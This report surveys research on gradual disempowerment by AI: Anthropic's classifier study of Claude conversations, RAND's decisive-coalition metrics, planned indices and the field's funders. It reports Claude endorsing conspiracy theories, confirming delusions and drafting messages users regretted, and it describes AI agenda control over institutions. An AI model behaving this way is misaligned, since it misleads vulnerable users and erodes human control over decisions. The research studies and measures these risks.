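| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life |

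The commonly reported figure, that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, depends heavily on the threshold for "severe". Action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, where users regularly ask what they should do and leave significant decisions to the AI. The researchers found moderate or severe potential for distortion of reality in about 7,200 conversations, of value judgements in 7,900 and of actions in 13,200. Some conversations probably belong to more than one group, so between 0.9% and 1.9% of the sample was rated moderate or severe in at least one category.

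The most common amplifying factor was severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which users submit to the AI as a master or a god, in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations where each factor was more severe.

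The potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Sharma and colleagues found them for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In the first group, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In the second, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the same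 conversation to say so.

In most of these exchanges, users asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them without pushing users towards a goal of its own. Users rarely objected. This resembles the 2025 paper's description of people voluntarily giving up influence in small, convenient steps.

Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but its accuracy is hard to judge from this main figure because the standard is lenient on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all except those a human rated "severe". The first filter also screened out slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The authors warn against treating the rates as precise.

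### The trend and the ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased in the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

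The rates rose around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone would have caused a sudden jump. People also started discussing risky subjects more often, but this explains at most part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

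Better models alone could produce such a trend. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 of them to complain about wrong answers, and 20 of the 1,000 have disempowerment potential. If a new model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 3.3%, though no more people are at risk. The trend is therefore weak evidence that AI is disempowering more people over time.

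Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average, for all three kinds. Approval was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, but it was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. A company that relied only on approval ratings would therefore miss this last harm or mistake it for success.

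Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The paper also acknowledges that people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case a high rating would not be a mistake.

If developers train models on what users like, such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that developers use during training to score answers by how much people would prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose from larger and larger sets of these answers. If it preferred disempowering answers, it should have chosen them more often as the sets grew. Their share hardly changed in either direction. At least this preference model, which Anthropic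 had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not fully reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it did not steer away from disempowering answers either. The program that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

This is relevant to the 2025 paper's fourth claim, that AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. The ratings are one such incentive, but the experiment suggests that a developer can keep them from having much effect.

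### What one company's logs can show

The study comes closer to answering Krueger's objection than adoption figures do, because it would not count a programmer as disempowered merely for using AI. But that is partly because its first filter removes purely technical conversations, so it would probably also leave out a programmer who can no longer tell whether the code works.

The definition also excludes most loss of skill. For example, Sharma and colleagues do not consider people less empowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing a skill counts only if someone needs it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. That is reasonable for an individual, but in the hypothetical housing office the officers' lost skill is the main problem even if they all have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, because the town needs somebody who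 can detect a bad decision.

The logs cover consumer conversations on Claude.ai, so they may not include the people with the most to lose. For example, a family whose application the housing office rejects may never have used Claude. The logs would also not include a bank's use of a model built into its own lending software. Users of other assistants may behave differently, and other models may respond differently to the same request.

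Even within Claude.ai, the results count conversations, not people. A thousand severe conversations could come from a thousand people who had one each, which would suggest a weak effect on many users, or from twenty people who had fifty each, which would suggest a grave effect on a few. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but that figure can't be converted into a number of people. Following the same users over time would help, as would interviews and controlled trials.

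Researchers can establish from the logs that some people let an AI make personal judgements for them, that they often like doing so, and that some later regret it. The researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis. If several did, and followed users across conversations, they could show how common the pattern is among chatbot users. They would still learn little about institutions, such as whether a parliament can overrule its advisers.

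Sharma and colleagues propose a way that situational disempowerment could contribute to gradual disempowerment. In their account, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before AI systems replace people. If the teams win because they are faster, but their members have let the AI's judgements displace their own, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing it. No data yet show this happening. They also state that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment, so a low rate of situational disempowerment in chat logs would not refute the larger argument.

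### RAND's model of collective decisions

Institutions make many important decisions through groups. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure who controls these decisions. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

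Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are sets of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. The metrics are how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. If AI systems are among the decision-makers, the third metric shows whether people can still settle anything without them.

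For example, on a board of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

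The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI members, people still hold a majority of seats, but they can win without AI support only if all three agree. If the two AI systems always vote together, perhaps because they are copies of the same model, they need to persuade only one person. With three AI members, the AI systems can decide everything without any human vote. A rule that most board members must be human would prevent a board with three AI members but allow one with two.

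Throughout the table, there are ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change is visible only in which members they contain. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.

Another route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. Suppose the board shrinks from five people to three because software now does much of the work. Any two votes are then enough, so there are three minimal coalitions, all human. The composition metric looks perfect, and only the other two metrics reflect that fewer people control the result.

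The remaining route, agenda control, is harder to detect. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options that the AI leaves out. For example, if five board members vote on a shortlist of three proposals that an AI picked from thirty, someone who examines only the vote still finds ten all-human coalitions. If the shortlist counts as part of the decision, a proposal needs the AI as well as three board members to succeed. Every minimal coalition for approving a proposal then has four members, and none is all human. The metrics can reveal agenda control, but only if the person applying them already knows that the AI is filtering the options and treats it as a decision-maker.

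The same difficulty arises when members vote as an AI adviser recommends, because they formally hold all the power. Krueger's test with planted errors would show whether they use that power, so the two methods complement each other.

### The end state and the recommendations

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this point, beyond which people might be unable to recover control. Boudreaux gives several reasons for this: AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated.

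However, the end state by itself measures only how concentrated power is. A human dictator who settles every question also forms a single minimal coalition. Conversely, a board of five AI systems that vote independently has ten minimal coalitions and so has not reached the end state, though no person has any say in its decisions. Anyone monitoring the distance to the end state would also need to track whether the coalition members are humans or AI systems. Boudreaux's reasons for irreversibility likewise come from outside the mathematics. The model can describe a board with no human majority, but whether the people who appointed the board can dissolve it depends on law, skill and force.

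Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

- Researchers should develop evaluations that measure whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or filters the options people see.
- Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.
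- Organisations and governments should track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change may look alarming.
- Organisations should test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise and procedures.

The last of these is the most useful for the housing office. The council could switch the agent off for two weeks every year and record how many applications the officers decide and how many of those decisions survive an appeal. A steady decline would be clear evidence of growing dependence, even if the officers had full legal authority throughout.

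RAND also suggests simpler signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate can mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking its work. Suppose an agent makes errors in 100 of 1,000 drafts and officers correct 90 of them, but some years later they correct only 10. If the agent now makes 11 errors, the officers still catch about the same share, but if it still makes 100, they have almost stopped checking. Only an independent count of the errors, for example from planted ones, can show which has happened.

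In June 2026 Boudreaux and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Auditing a board with written voting rules would be fairly simple, but it is less clear how to list the decisive coalitions in a market or a culture, where millions of people influence the outcome without voting on it. The coalition model therefore fits the 2025 paper's argument about states better than its arguments about the economy and culture.

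### Two planned indices

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues proposed the *AI Power Disparity Index*, which would cover society more broadly, at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. The five researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, the Australian National University and the research institute Data & Society. They want the index to give policymakers a simple way to compare places and follow changes in power over AI, as the Human Development Index did for living standards.

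The index would track power among groups of people and organisations that shape AI, including technology companies, academia and civil society. It builds on a tradition going back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The proposed dimensions are the bases of power (such as money or computing resources), the means of using it, its scope and its degree. Considering several dimensions should help avoid the common mistake of counting only resources.

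The index has no data yet. An OECD handbook divides building an index into ten steps, and Kim and colleagues concentrate on the first, the theoretical framework. They recommend choosing the indicators through a process based on the Delphi method. Experts from the different groups would answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with whoever is most senior, but the final index will depend on who takes part.

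Even when finished, the index would be better suited to tracking concentrated power and the intelligence curse than to testing whether everyone loses influence, which is the 2025 paper's question. By design, it measures the power of those who shape algorithms, not that of the algorithms themselves. It should register a few companies gaining control of most AI. But if the directors of those companies then lost control of their firms to automated systems, the index might show no further change, because it would still attribute the power to the companies.

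Turan, Kulveit and others were working on the Gradual Disempowerment Index in August 2025, when Duvenaud described the plan to 80,000 Hours. The index is meant to turn the argument about gradual disempowerment into concrete questions on which experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) can give probabilities. Until then, Duvenaud said, anyone who disagreed had to write a paper or appear on a podcast.

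Turan is the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, which would be a natural host for a disempowerment index. In July 2026 the three indexes it listed covered the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030, and threats to American democracy, but not disempowerment.

Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* gives an idea of how a disempowerment index could work. Metaculus says it built the index with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who chose 39 indicators in six areas, including electoral integrity, political rights and civil liberties. Forecasters then predict specific events, with $10,000 in prizes for accuracy. Political scientists already broadly agree on what an unfair election looks like, but a disempowerment index would first have to specify what a group of people wants, and then how to tell that the group cannot get it.

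One could ask what share of the restrictions on uses of AI approved by popular vote will still be in force two years later. This would address Krueger's objection better than a question about adoption, because it would measure whether people get what they have chosen. It would still miss agenda control, where restrictions never reach a vote. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this power to keep issues off the agenda, and Kim and colleagues include it in their review of theories of power.

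Economic forecasts are more developed. *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026) discusses forecasts that total employment could fall by 2035, which differ strikingly from official American projections. A fall in employment would support the premise that the economy depends less on people, but it would not show that people lose influence as a result. Employment could also fall because people in a rich society chose to work less.

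Duvenaud also thinks people will fight over economic measures. If a law guaranteed humans 10% of GDP, human-AI hybrids would have a strong reason to demand recognition as humans. The official share could then stay high while most of the money went to what he called "machine imposters", or to successors that people had sincerely come to regard as human. An index that influences policy becomes worth manipulating, and people would be least able to defend this one's definitions when it was most important.

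### Individuals, institutions and societies

These measures track different things and can move in opposite directions. A minister might get honest advice from an AI and judge it by their own values, so a study of the minister's conversations would find nothing wrong. But if the AI also chose which problems the minister saw, RAND's metrics could show a serious loss of human agency, provided somebody knew about the filtering. Conversely, millions of people could let AI write their love letters without affecting who controls institutions such as the central bank.

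Concentration of power can occur without a loss of human control. If a dozen executives used obedient AI systems to run most of the economy, the power disparity index would be very high. Fabien Roger would count that as people staying in charge, though most people would have lost their influence.

Some connections between the three measures are plausible. Voters with false beliefs are worse at holding a government to account, and officials who depend on AI in their private lives may defer to it at work. Researchers could test for a link by taking two of the measures in the same place, for example by surveying a council's staff about their use of AI and then planting errors in their files to see whether they notice. Until they find one, a rise in one measure is not evidence of a rise in another, and an average of all three could hide a serious decline in one of them.

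### Results that would count against the thesis

Rising wealth and satisfaction would not refute the paper's argument, since life may improve for a long time even if the argument is correct. Duvenaud compares this to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal seems to show that the farmer cares about the turkey, but is equally good evidence that the farmer is fattening it. If no observation could distinguish lasting improvement from improvement that precedes disempowerment, the thesis would be untestable until it was too late to act.

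Tests of control are more informative than measures of comfort, because their results should differ depending on whether people are losing influence. The gradual disempowerment thesis assumes that people lose influence as systems need them less. Researchers could test this by following forty councils for ten years, twenty that give most of their casework to AI and twenty that keep it with people. Each year they would record how many of the policy changes councillors vote for appear in decisions within six months, how many planted errors staff catch, and whether the office can work without AI for two weeks.

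If the heavily automated councils did as well as the others on all three, that would be evidence against the premise. The evidence would be stronger if they had cut their human staff and faced pressure to save money, since the paper predicts that competition will weaken such safeguards. Steadily worsening results, with faster declines where automation went further, would support the premise. The support would be stronger if councils noticed the decline and failed to reverse it, because the paper predicts a loss that people can't easily undo. A recovery after some retraining would suggest an ordinary management problem.

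Wealthier or better-run councils might automate first, so researchers would need to compare similar councils or randomly choose which ones adopt AI. Councils are also only one part of a state. Similar tests could cover companies, by checking whether shareholders' votes still change what a highly automated firm does. A good result in every sector would be strong evidence against the fifth claim, that losses in one system spread to others.

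Supporters would also have to state in advance when they expect the loss to appear. In the board example, people lose most of their all-human coalitions when the first AI member joins, but the AI members cannot decide alone until there are three. Real institutions may have similar thresholds. Someone who expects no visible loss until AI does 90% of the work should say so now, because otherwise ten years of good results with AI doing 50% of the work would not count for or against the thesis.

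## Which organisations took up the problem and who paid them

Few of the organisations interested in gradual disempowerment have the researchers, access and steady money that a ten-year study of forty councils would need. By late 2026, only a handful of projects existed mainly to work on the problem. Some other groups had shifted part of their work to it, and others only listed it among problems that deserve attention. Most of the traceable grant money came from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The money supported ACS as a whole, not specifically its work on gradual disempowerment.

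### Projects founded for the problem

AHA Labs, short for AI for Human Agency, is a very small project and the clearest example of one founded for gradual disempowerment. Its lead, Nowe Moore, studied language, cognition and computer science at Penn and Cambridge. Its informal mentors include current and former Google employees and MATS researchers. AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* (2026) gives no legal form for the project, which was still looking for researchers and funders that year. It planned to produce preliminary results and a prototype monitoring tool by the end of 2026.

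Moore defines gradual disempowerment as people losing the ability to follow how decisions are made, to make them without AI, or to affect the outcome when they do make them. The proposed pilot study begins with a focus group of professionals, who help sort decisions into types such as filtering, ranking or recommending. Moore assumes that ranking tasks go wrong in similar ways across fields such as hiring and medicine, so researchers don't have to start again in each one.

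Experiments would then test AI models under conditions that impair human judgement, such as time pressure or ambiguous information, and record how often the models make mistakes and how often they discourage people from checking. Volunteers would also share their real conversations with AI and fill in a short daily questionnaire, to show how often people give up control in practice. Moore would combine the results into an expected risk for each type of decision and each condition.

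Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of rankings under time pressure, and people accept 60% of its rankings unchecked. If the two are unrelated, people accept six faulty rankings in every hundred without checking them. If the model makes mistakes in 2% of filtering tasks and people accept 90% unchecked, the figure is just under two in a hundred. An office could use such numbers to decide where its staff should slow down.

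But this score would fall to zero if the model stopped making mistakes, even if nobody checked its work. AHA Labs itself warns that people could lose their influence to an AI that is never wrong. The measure of how models behave might correct for this if it gets enough weight in the final formula. The loss of effect on outcomes is even harder to measure, because a person's chats and questionnaire answers can't show what an institution later did with that person's decision.

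Equilibria Network is a borderline case because gradual disempowerment is only one example of the problems it works on. It describes itself as a non-profit that studies collective intelligence, meaning how groups think and decide together, in relation to AI. It uses methods from complex-systems science to look for "partial solutions to problems like Gradual Disempowerment". Its newsletter dates from around 2025, but its short public description doesn't include staff names, a founding date or results. Its approach is close to that of ACS, which also studies systems of many interacting agents.

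### Workshop Labs

After publishing "The Intelligence Curse" in April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine tried to act on the problem by co-founding a company, Workshop Labs, with Drago as chief executive and Laine as chief technology officer. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Drago and Laine describe its purpose as keeping people integral to the economy by helping them teach their skills to AI systems that they control. The systems would be "verifiably private", meaning users would not have to take the company's word that their data was safe.

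For example, if a patent translator corrects the output of an ordinary commercial model, its developer may train the next version on the corrections, and clients may then no longer need the translator. If the translator uses a private model instead, the corrections improve a system that only the translator controls. Clients who want its quality have to keep paying the translator, so the translator keeps some bargaining power as AI improves.

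Drago made a broader version of this case on a podcast, which The Cognitive Revolution republished as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse, w/ Luke Drago of Workshop Labs* before the company launched publicly. He recommended investing in open-source AI so that intelligence becomes a cheap commodity and model owners can't charge excessive prices for it. He also wanted companies to let users control their economically valuable data, and advised individuals to guard their know-how.

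The plan directly addresses the economic part of the 2025 paper's argument by trying to preserve the need for people, which implicit alignment depends on. Its weakness is that it works only if private knowledge stays valuable. If a general model can learn patent translation from millions of published patents, a translator's corrections add little, and controlling them gives the translator no bargaining power. The plan also does less for people when a general model already has most of the skills their work requires.

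In 2026 Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines, a much larger AI company. *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* summarises a post in which Soumith Chintala of Thinking Machines described the aim as pursuing AI that amplifies people instead of replacing them. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had co-founded the company in February 2025 with other OpenAI researchers, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion from investors, roughly 58 times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for such grants, recommended for all its applicants that year.

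Drago and Laine's account of the move gives no price or other terms. Both became members of technical staff, and they write that the mission "to build AI compatible with human freedoms and institutions continues" at the new company. This goal is vaguer than keeping people integral to the economy, because a company could build AI compatible with free institutions and still sell it to employers who want fewer staff.

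### What became of the Workshop Labs mission

Thinking Machines' essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, shares much of the founders' reasoning. It cites "The Intelligence Curse" and accepts its argument about the incentives of those in power. It also objects to a few companies deciding the values of the AI that everyone uses. It proposes letting users change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because instructions typed into a prompt leave the model's deeper habits in place.

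Thinking Machines also argues in the essay that much useful knowledge is local and never written down. A shopkeeper knows why certain goods belong by the door, and that knowledge changes with the customers. AI can advance without people in mathematics and chess, because the rules are fixed and visible to everyone. Thinking Machines concludes that in most work AI will need continuing contact with the people who do it. It wants to measure what people and AI achieve together, as Douglas proposed in 2025, and not only how long an AI can work alone.

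On 15 July 2026 the company released a model with public weights, which users can adapt through its Tinker service. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) presents it as a step in the same mission. The full model has 975 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up almost two terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer. An individual would have to use the smaller version, compress the model heavily, or rent computers. Open weights give users a choice of supplier, which reduces the power of any one company, but most individuals would still depend on some supplier.

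A more important change is who owns the adapted model. Workshop Labs wanted individuals to control AI trained on their skills, whereas the Thinking Machines essay mostly describes organisations that own and tailor their AI. If the translator's employer owns the model, each correction the translator makes could bring the employer closer to not needing one. Thinking Machines in effect replies that knowledge keeps changing, so good organisations will keep developing skilled people. That is plausible for a shop whose customers change every season, but less so for work where a few years of corrections cover nearly every case. An AI that learns continuously from people is also well placed to learn the unwritten knowledge that was supposed to keep them necessary.

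The business incentive may help, because a company that sells customisable models profits when its customers have something distinctive to add, whereas one selling a standard model may profit from absorbing what its customers know. But Thinking Machines also says that its models must compete at the frontier, so it faces the pressure that worried Kulveit and colleagues. If customers start preferring cheap, fully automated services, a company committed to human participation must change their minds or lose business.

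The founders still work on the research question as mentors. MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* describes a research stream on gradual disempowerment that they lead from Thinking Machines, with two half-hour meetings a week for each fellow. One possible project is to find economic and political trends that would show workers are being permanently replaced, and to specify what evidence would show that automation is not the cause. The stream compares this to "a METR graph for job loss", a reference to the evaluator METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete. Another project would seek ways to extend the "centaur period", when a person working with AI does better than AI alone.

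The third proposal reflects doubts about universal basic income. A government subject to the intelligence curse could stop paying it, so Drago and Laine want forms of redistribution that could survive a hostile government, such as a dividend tied to the location of data centres or a guaranteed share of computing power. A data centre is harder to move than a company's registered office, which gives a town some leverage while the machines are there. But a government could repeal a dividend as easily as a basic income unless residents could enforce their claim, and the stream's fellows are asked to find out what would make such a scheme last.

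### Organisations that turned part of their work to the problem

The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, predates the 2025 paper. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley founded it in 2021, and Deger Turan led it after Eckersley died in 2022. The institute started from Eckersley's comparison of markets to badly specified AI systems that pursue profit at the expense of what people want, an idea that resembles the paper's first and fourth claims. Its best-known product, Talk to the City, uses language models to sort thousands of survey answers into themes so that officials can see what a population thinks. This fits the paper's proposal to strengthen democratic processes. The institute's clearest link to gradual disempowerment is that Turan co-wrote the paper.

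Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, took its present form in early 2025 and studies how society could prepare for very rapid AI progress. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have worked there, and Davidson has written notes on the 2025 paper. Forethought has done more work on deliberate power grabs, including "AI-Enabled Coups", than on gradual disempowerment, and its staff have debated how much attention gradual disempowerment deserves.

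David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, has a non-profit called Evitable that tries to inform and organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. Halting that race would probably slow gradual disempowerment and also reduce the danger of a sudden takeover, and Evitable does not need to distinguish the two to make its case. It is therefore better described as a campaign against a common cause of several risks than as an organisation working on gradual disempowerment.

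Some of the most substantial work has come from organisations for which the problem is a sideline. Anthropic employed two of the researchers who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations, and RAND employed both researchers who developed the metrics of collective decisions. Universities pay Duvenaud and other academics who help run the workshops. None of this support is recorded as a grant for gradual disempowerment, so the grants alone understate how much work is going on. They better indicate how many people can count on working on the problem for years.

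### Organisations that list the problem

80,000 Hours profiles gradual disempowerment among its pressing problems but does not rank it numerically. It labels the profile "exploratory" and describes the problem as potentially very important, though it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. It thinks more people should clarify the problem and that some should probably focus on it.

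The profile gives several reasons to consider the problem less pressing. Advanced AI might help people solve it once they have avoided the other risks, as Greenblatt argued. AI that isn't scheming against people might cause some disempowerment but not an existential catastrophe. There may also be no good solutions, in which case working on even a serious risk could be a poor use of somebody's career. For now, 80,000 Hours recommends research, particularly by people trained in history, economics, philosophy or the social sciences as well as machine learning. It expects policy jobs to become more useful once the threat is better understood.

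80,000 Hours names four organisations where someone might do relevant research: ACS, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. It gives a reason only for ACS, which is that ACS led the work on the paper. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is mainly a funder, and a footnote discloses that it is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The list omits AHA Labs, Equilibria Network and Workshop Labs. A reader looking for a job on this specific problem would therefore find one group in Prague and three organisations with much wider interests.

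Rethink Priorities is an example of the latter. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded this American research non-profit in 2018, and its subjects include animal welfare, global health and AI. In the 80,000 Hours profile, it appears only as a place where someone might be able to study gradual disempowerment. MATS has a slightly stronger connection to the field, since it hosts the Drago and Laine stream. It also lists Drago's work under "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics", a category that newcomers to AI safety can now find beside policy and forecasting.

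### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which outside evaluators, called Recommenders, advise Tallinn on which organisations to support. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million. ACS was due to get $706,000, about 2% of the total and the seventeenth-largest of nearly ninety entries. The largest, $2,035,000, was for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

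Twelve evaluators took part, six in a main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. The fund added a simulated evaluator that averaged the views of all twelve.

| Evaluators | Recommended to all applicants | Recommended to ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $14.97 million | $17,000 |
| Freedom track | $13.99 million | $689,000 |
| Fairness track | $1.80 million | $0 |
| Simulated average | $3.58 million | $0 |

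Almost 98% of the recommendation for ACS therefore came from three people. The fund warns that the distinctions between tracks are less meaningful because evaluators crossed the boundaries substantially. The Freedom evaluators also supplied $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its work on AI takeover. The figures don't show that the fund regards gradual disempowerment as a threat to freedom, or that the other nine evaluators thought little of ACS.

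The allocation method is another reason for caution. Each evaluator states how valuable an additional dollar would be to each applicant, and this value usually falls as the applicant gets more. According to a 2023 description of the process, the evaluators then take turns allocating money through an algorithm. Suppose one evaluator wants ACS to have $700,000 and another wants it to have $200,000. If the first evaluator's money has already taken ACS past $200,000, the second will spend on other groups, and the table may show a zero beside a group that both like. The fund says its system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects with broad support.

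Tallinn also decided how much to defer to each evaluator. The Freedom track had an expected budget of $2 million to $4 million but accounted for almost $14 million, so its evaluators had more influence than the fund had planned. One of them was Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers disempowerment the baseline outcome even with aligned AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described the accumulative route to catastrophe, was in the Fairness track, which recommended nothing for ACS. The published totals don't show how either of them judged ACS.

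Only $400,000 of the $706,000 was guaranteed. The other $306,000 was a matching pledge. Tallinn would add $1.50, a rate ACS had chosen, for each dollar ACS received from other donors by 31 December 2025. ACS needed $204,000 from those donors to claim the full pledge, which would have given it $910,000 altogether. The announcement predates the deadline, and there is no public confirmation of how much ACS claimed.

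The fund designed these pledges to make organisations less dependent on it. Applicants who accepted one also received a boost in the evaluation, because the algorithm counted the effect of the outside money they would have to raise. ACS may therefore have received a larger recommendation than it would have without the condition, but it also risked losing some of the money.

The recommendation was for general support, through Epistea, so ACS could spend it on any of its research. The group's recent output suggests that about 40% of its work concerns gradual disempowerment. That share of the recommendation would be $282,000, or 0.8% of the round. If the share is between a quarter and a half, the amount is between $177,000 and $353,000. The guaranteed $400,000 would pay two researchers for a year at the middle of the salary range ACS advertised in October 2025, before any other costs.

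Several other recipients have some connection with the problem. These recommendations were also all for general support, either of the whole organisation or of a team within it.

| Recipient | Recommended | Connection with gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Other RAND researchers may have done the work on decisive coalitions |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | Turan runs it, and it could host a disempowerment index |
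| Rethink Priorities, two teams | $194,000 | 80,000 Hours names it as a possible place for research |
| Forethought | $103,000 | Its researchers study closely related risks |

Together with ACS, these recipients account for $2.8 million, or 8% of the round. That figure greatly overstates spending on gradual disempowerment, since most of their work is about other things. Rethink Priorities also receives money for several independent groups as their legal host, so its total receipts overstate its own income. The list doesn't include Equilibria Network, AHA Labs, the AI Objectives Institute, Evitable or Workshop Labs, which may have had other funders or not applied.

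### Earlier grants to ACS and the 2026 round

Tallinn had supported ACS since its first year, well before the paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 in the first half of 2022, again as general support through Epistea. For 2023, Longterm Wiki's *General Support of ACS* reports $58,000, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $12,000 from its own process and $231,500 from Tallinn through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time.

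Lightspeed paid in two instalments, $185,500 and then $46,000. The wiki's 2023 total of $58,000 equals the second instalment plus the fund's $12,000, so that total probably omits the first instalment. The correct total is about four times as large.

| Round | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightspeed Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $425,000 | – | $425,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | $12,000 | $231,500 | $243,500 |
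| 2025 | $706,000 | – | $706,000 |

These three rounds total $1,374,500, including the conditional pledge, all of it from Tallinn. Nearly half dates from before the paper, when ACS was mostly working on alignment interfaces and hierarchical agency. Flexible funding for an unproven theory thus helped sustain the group that later led the work on gradual disempowerment, which no project was addressing by name in 2022.

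The field's researchers and grant evaluators come from the same network. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Turan was a main-track evaluator in the second half of 2024, shortly before the publication of the paper, which Turan co-wrote. Evaluators who know the argument can recognise good work on it, but the overlap also makes the field depend on a few people's judgement as well as on one person's wealth.

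The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026. It expected to announce the main results in September and those of three themed rounds by the end of November. It does not appear to have published a list yet, so it is unclear whether ACS or any newer group will receive money.

The 2026 track descriptions cover related problems but don't name gradual disempowerment. The Freedom track is about how to avoid concentrations of authority, which fits power grabs and the intelligence curse better than a loss of influence by everyone. The Fairness track is about how AI could "empower the disempowered", meaning people who already have little wealth or power.

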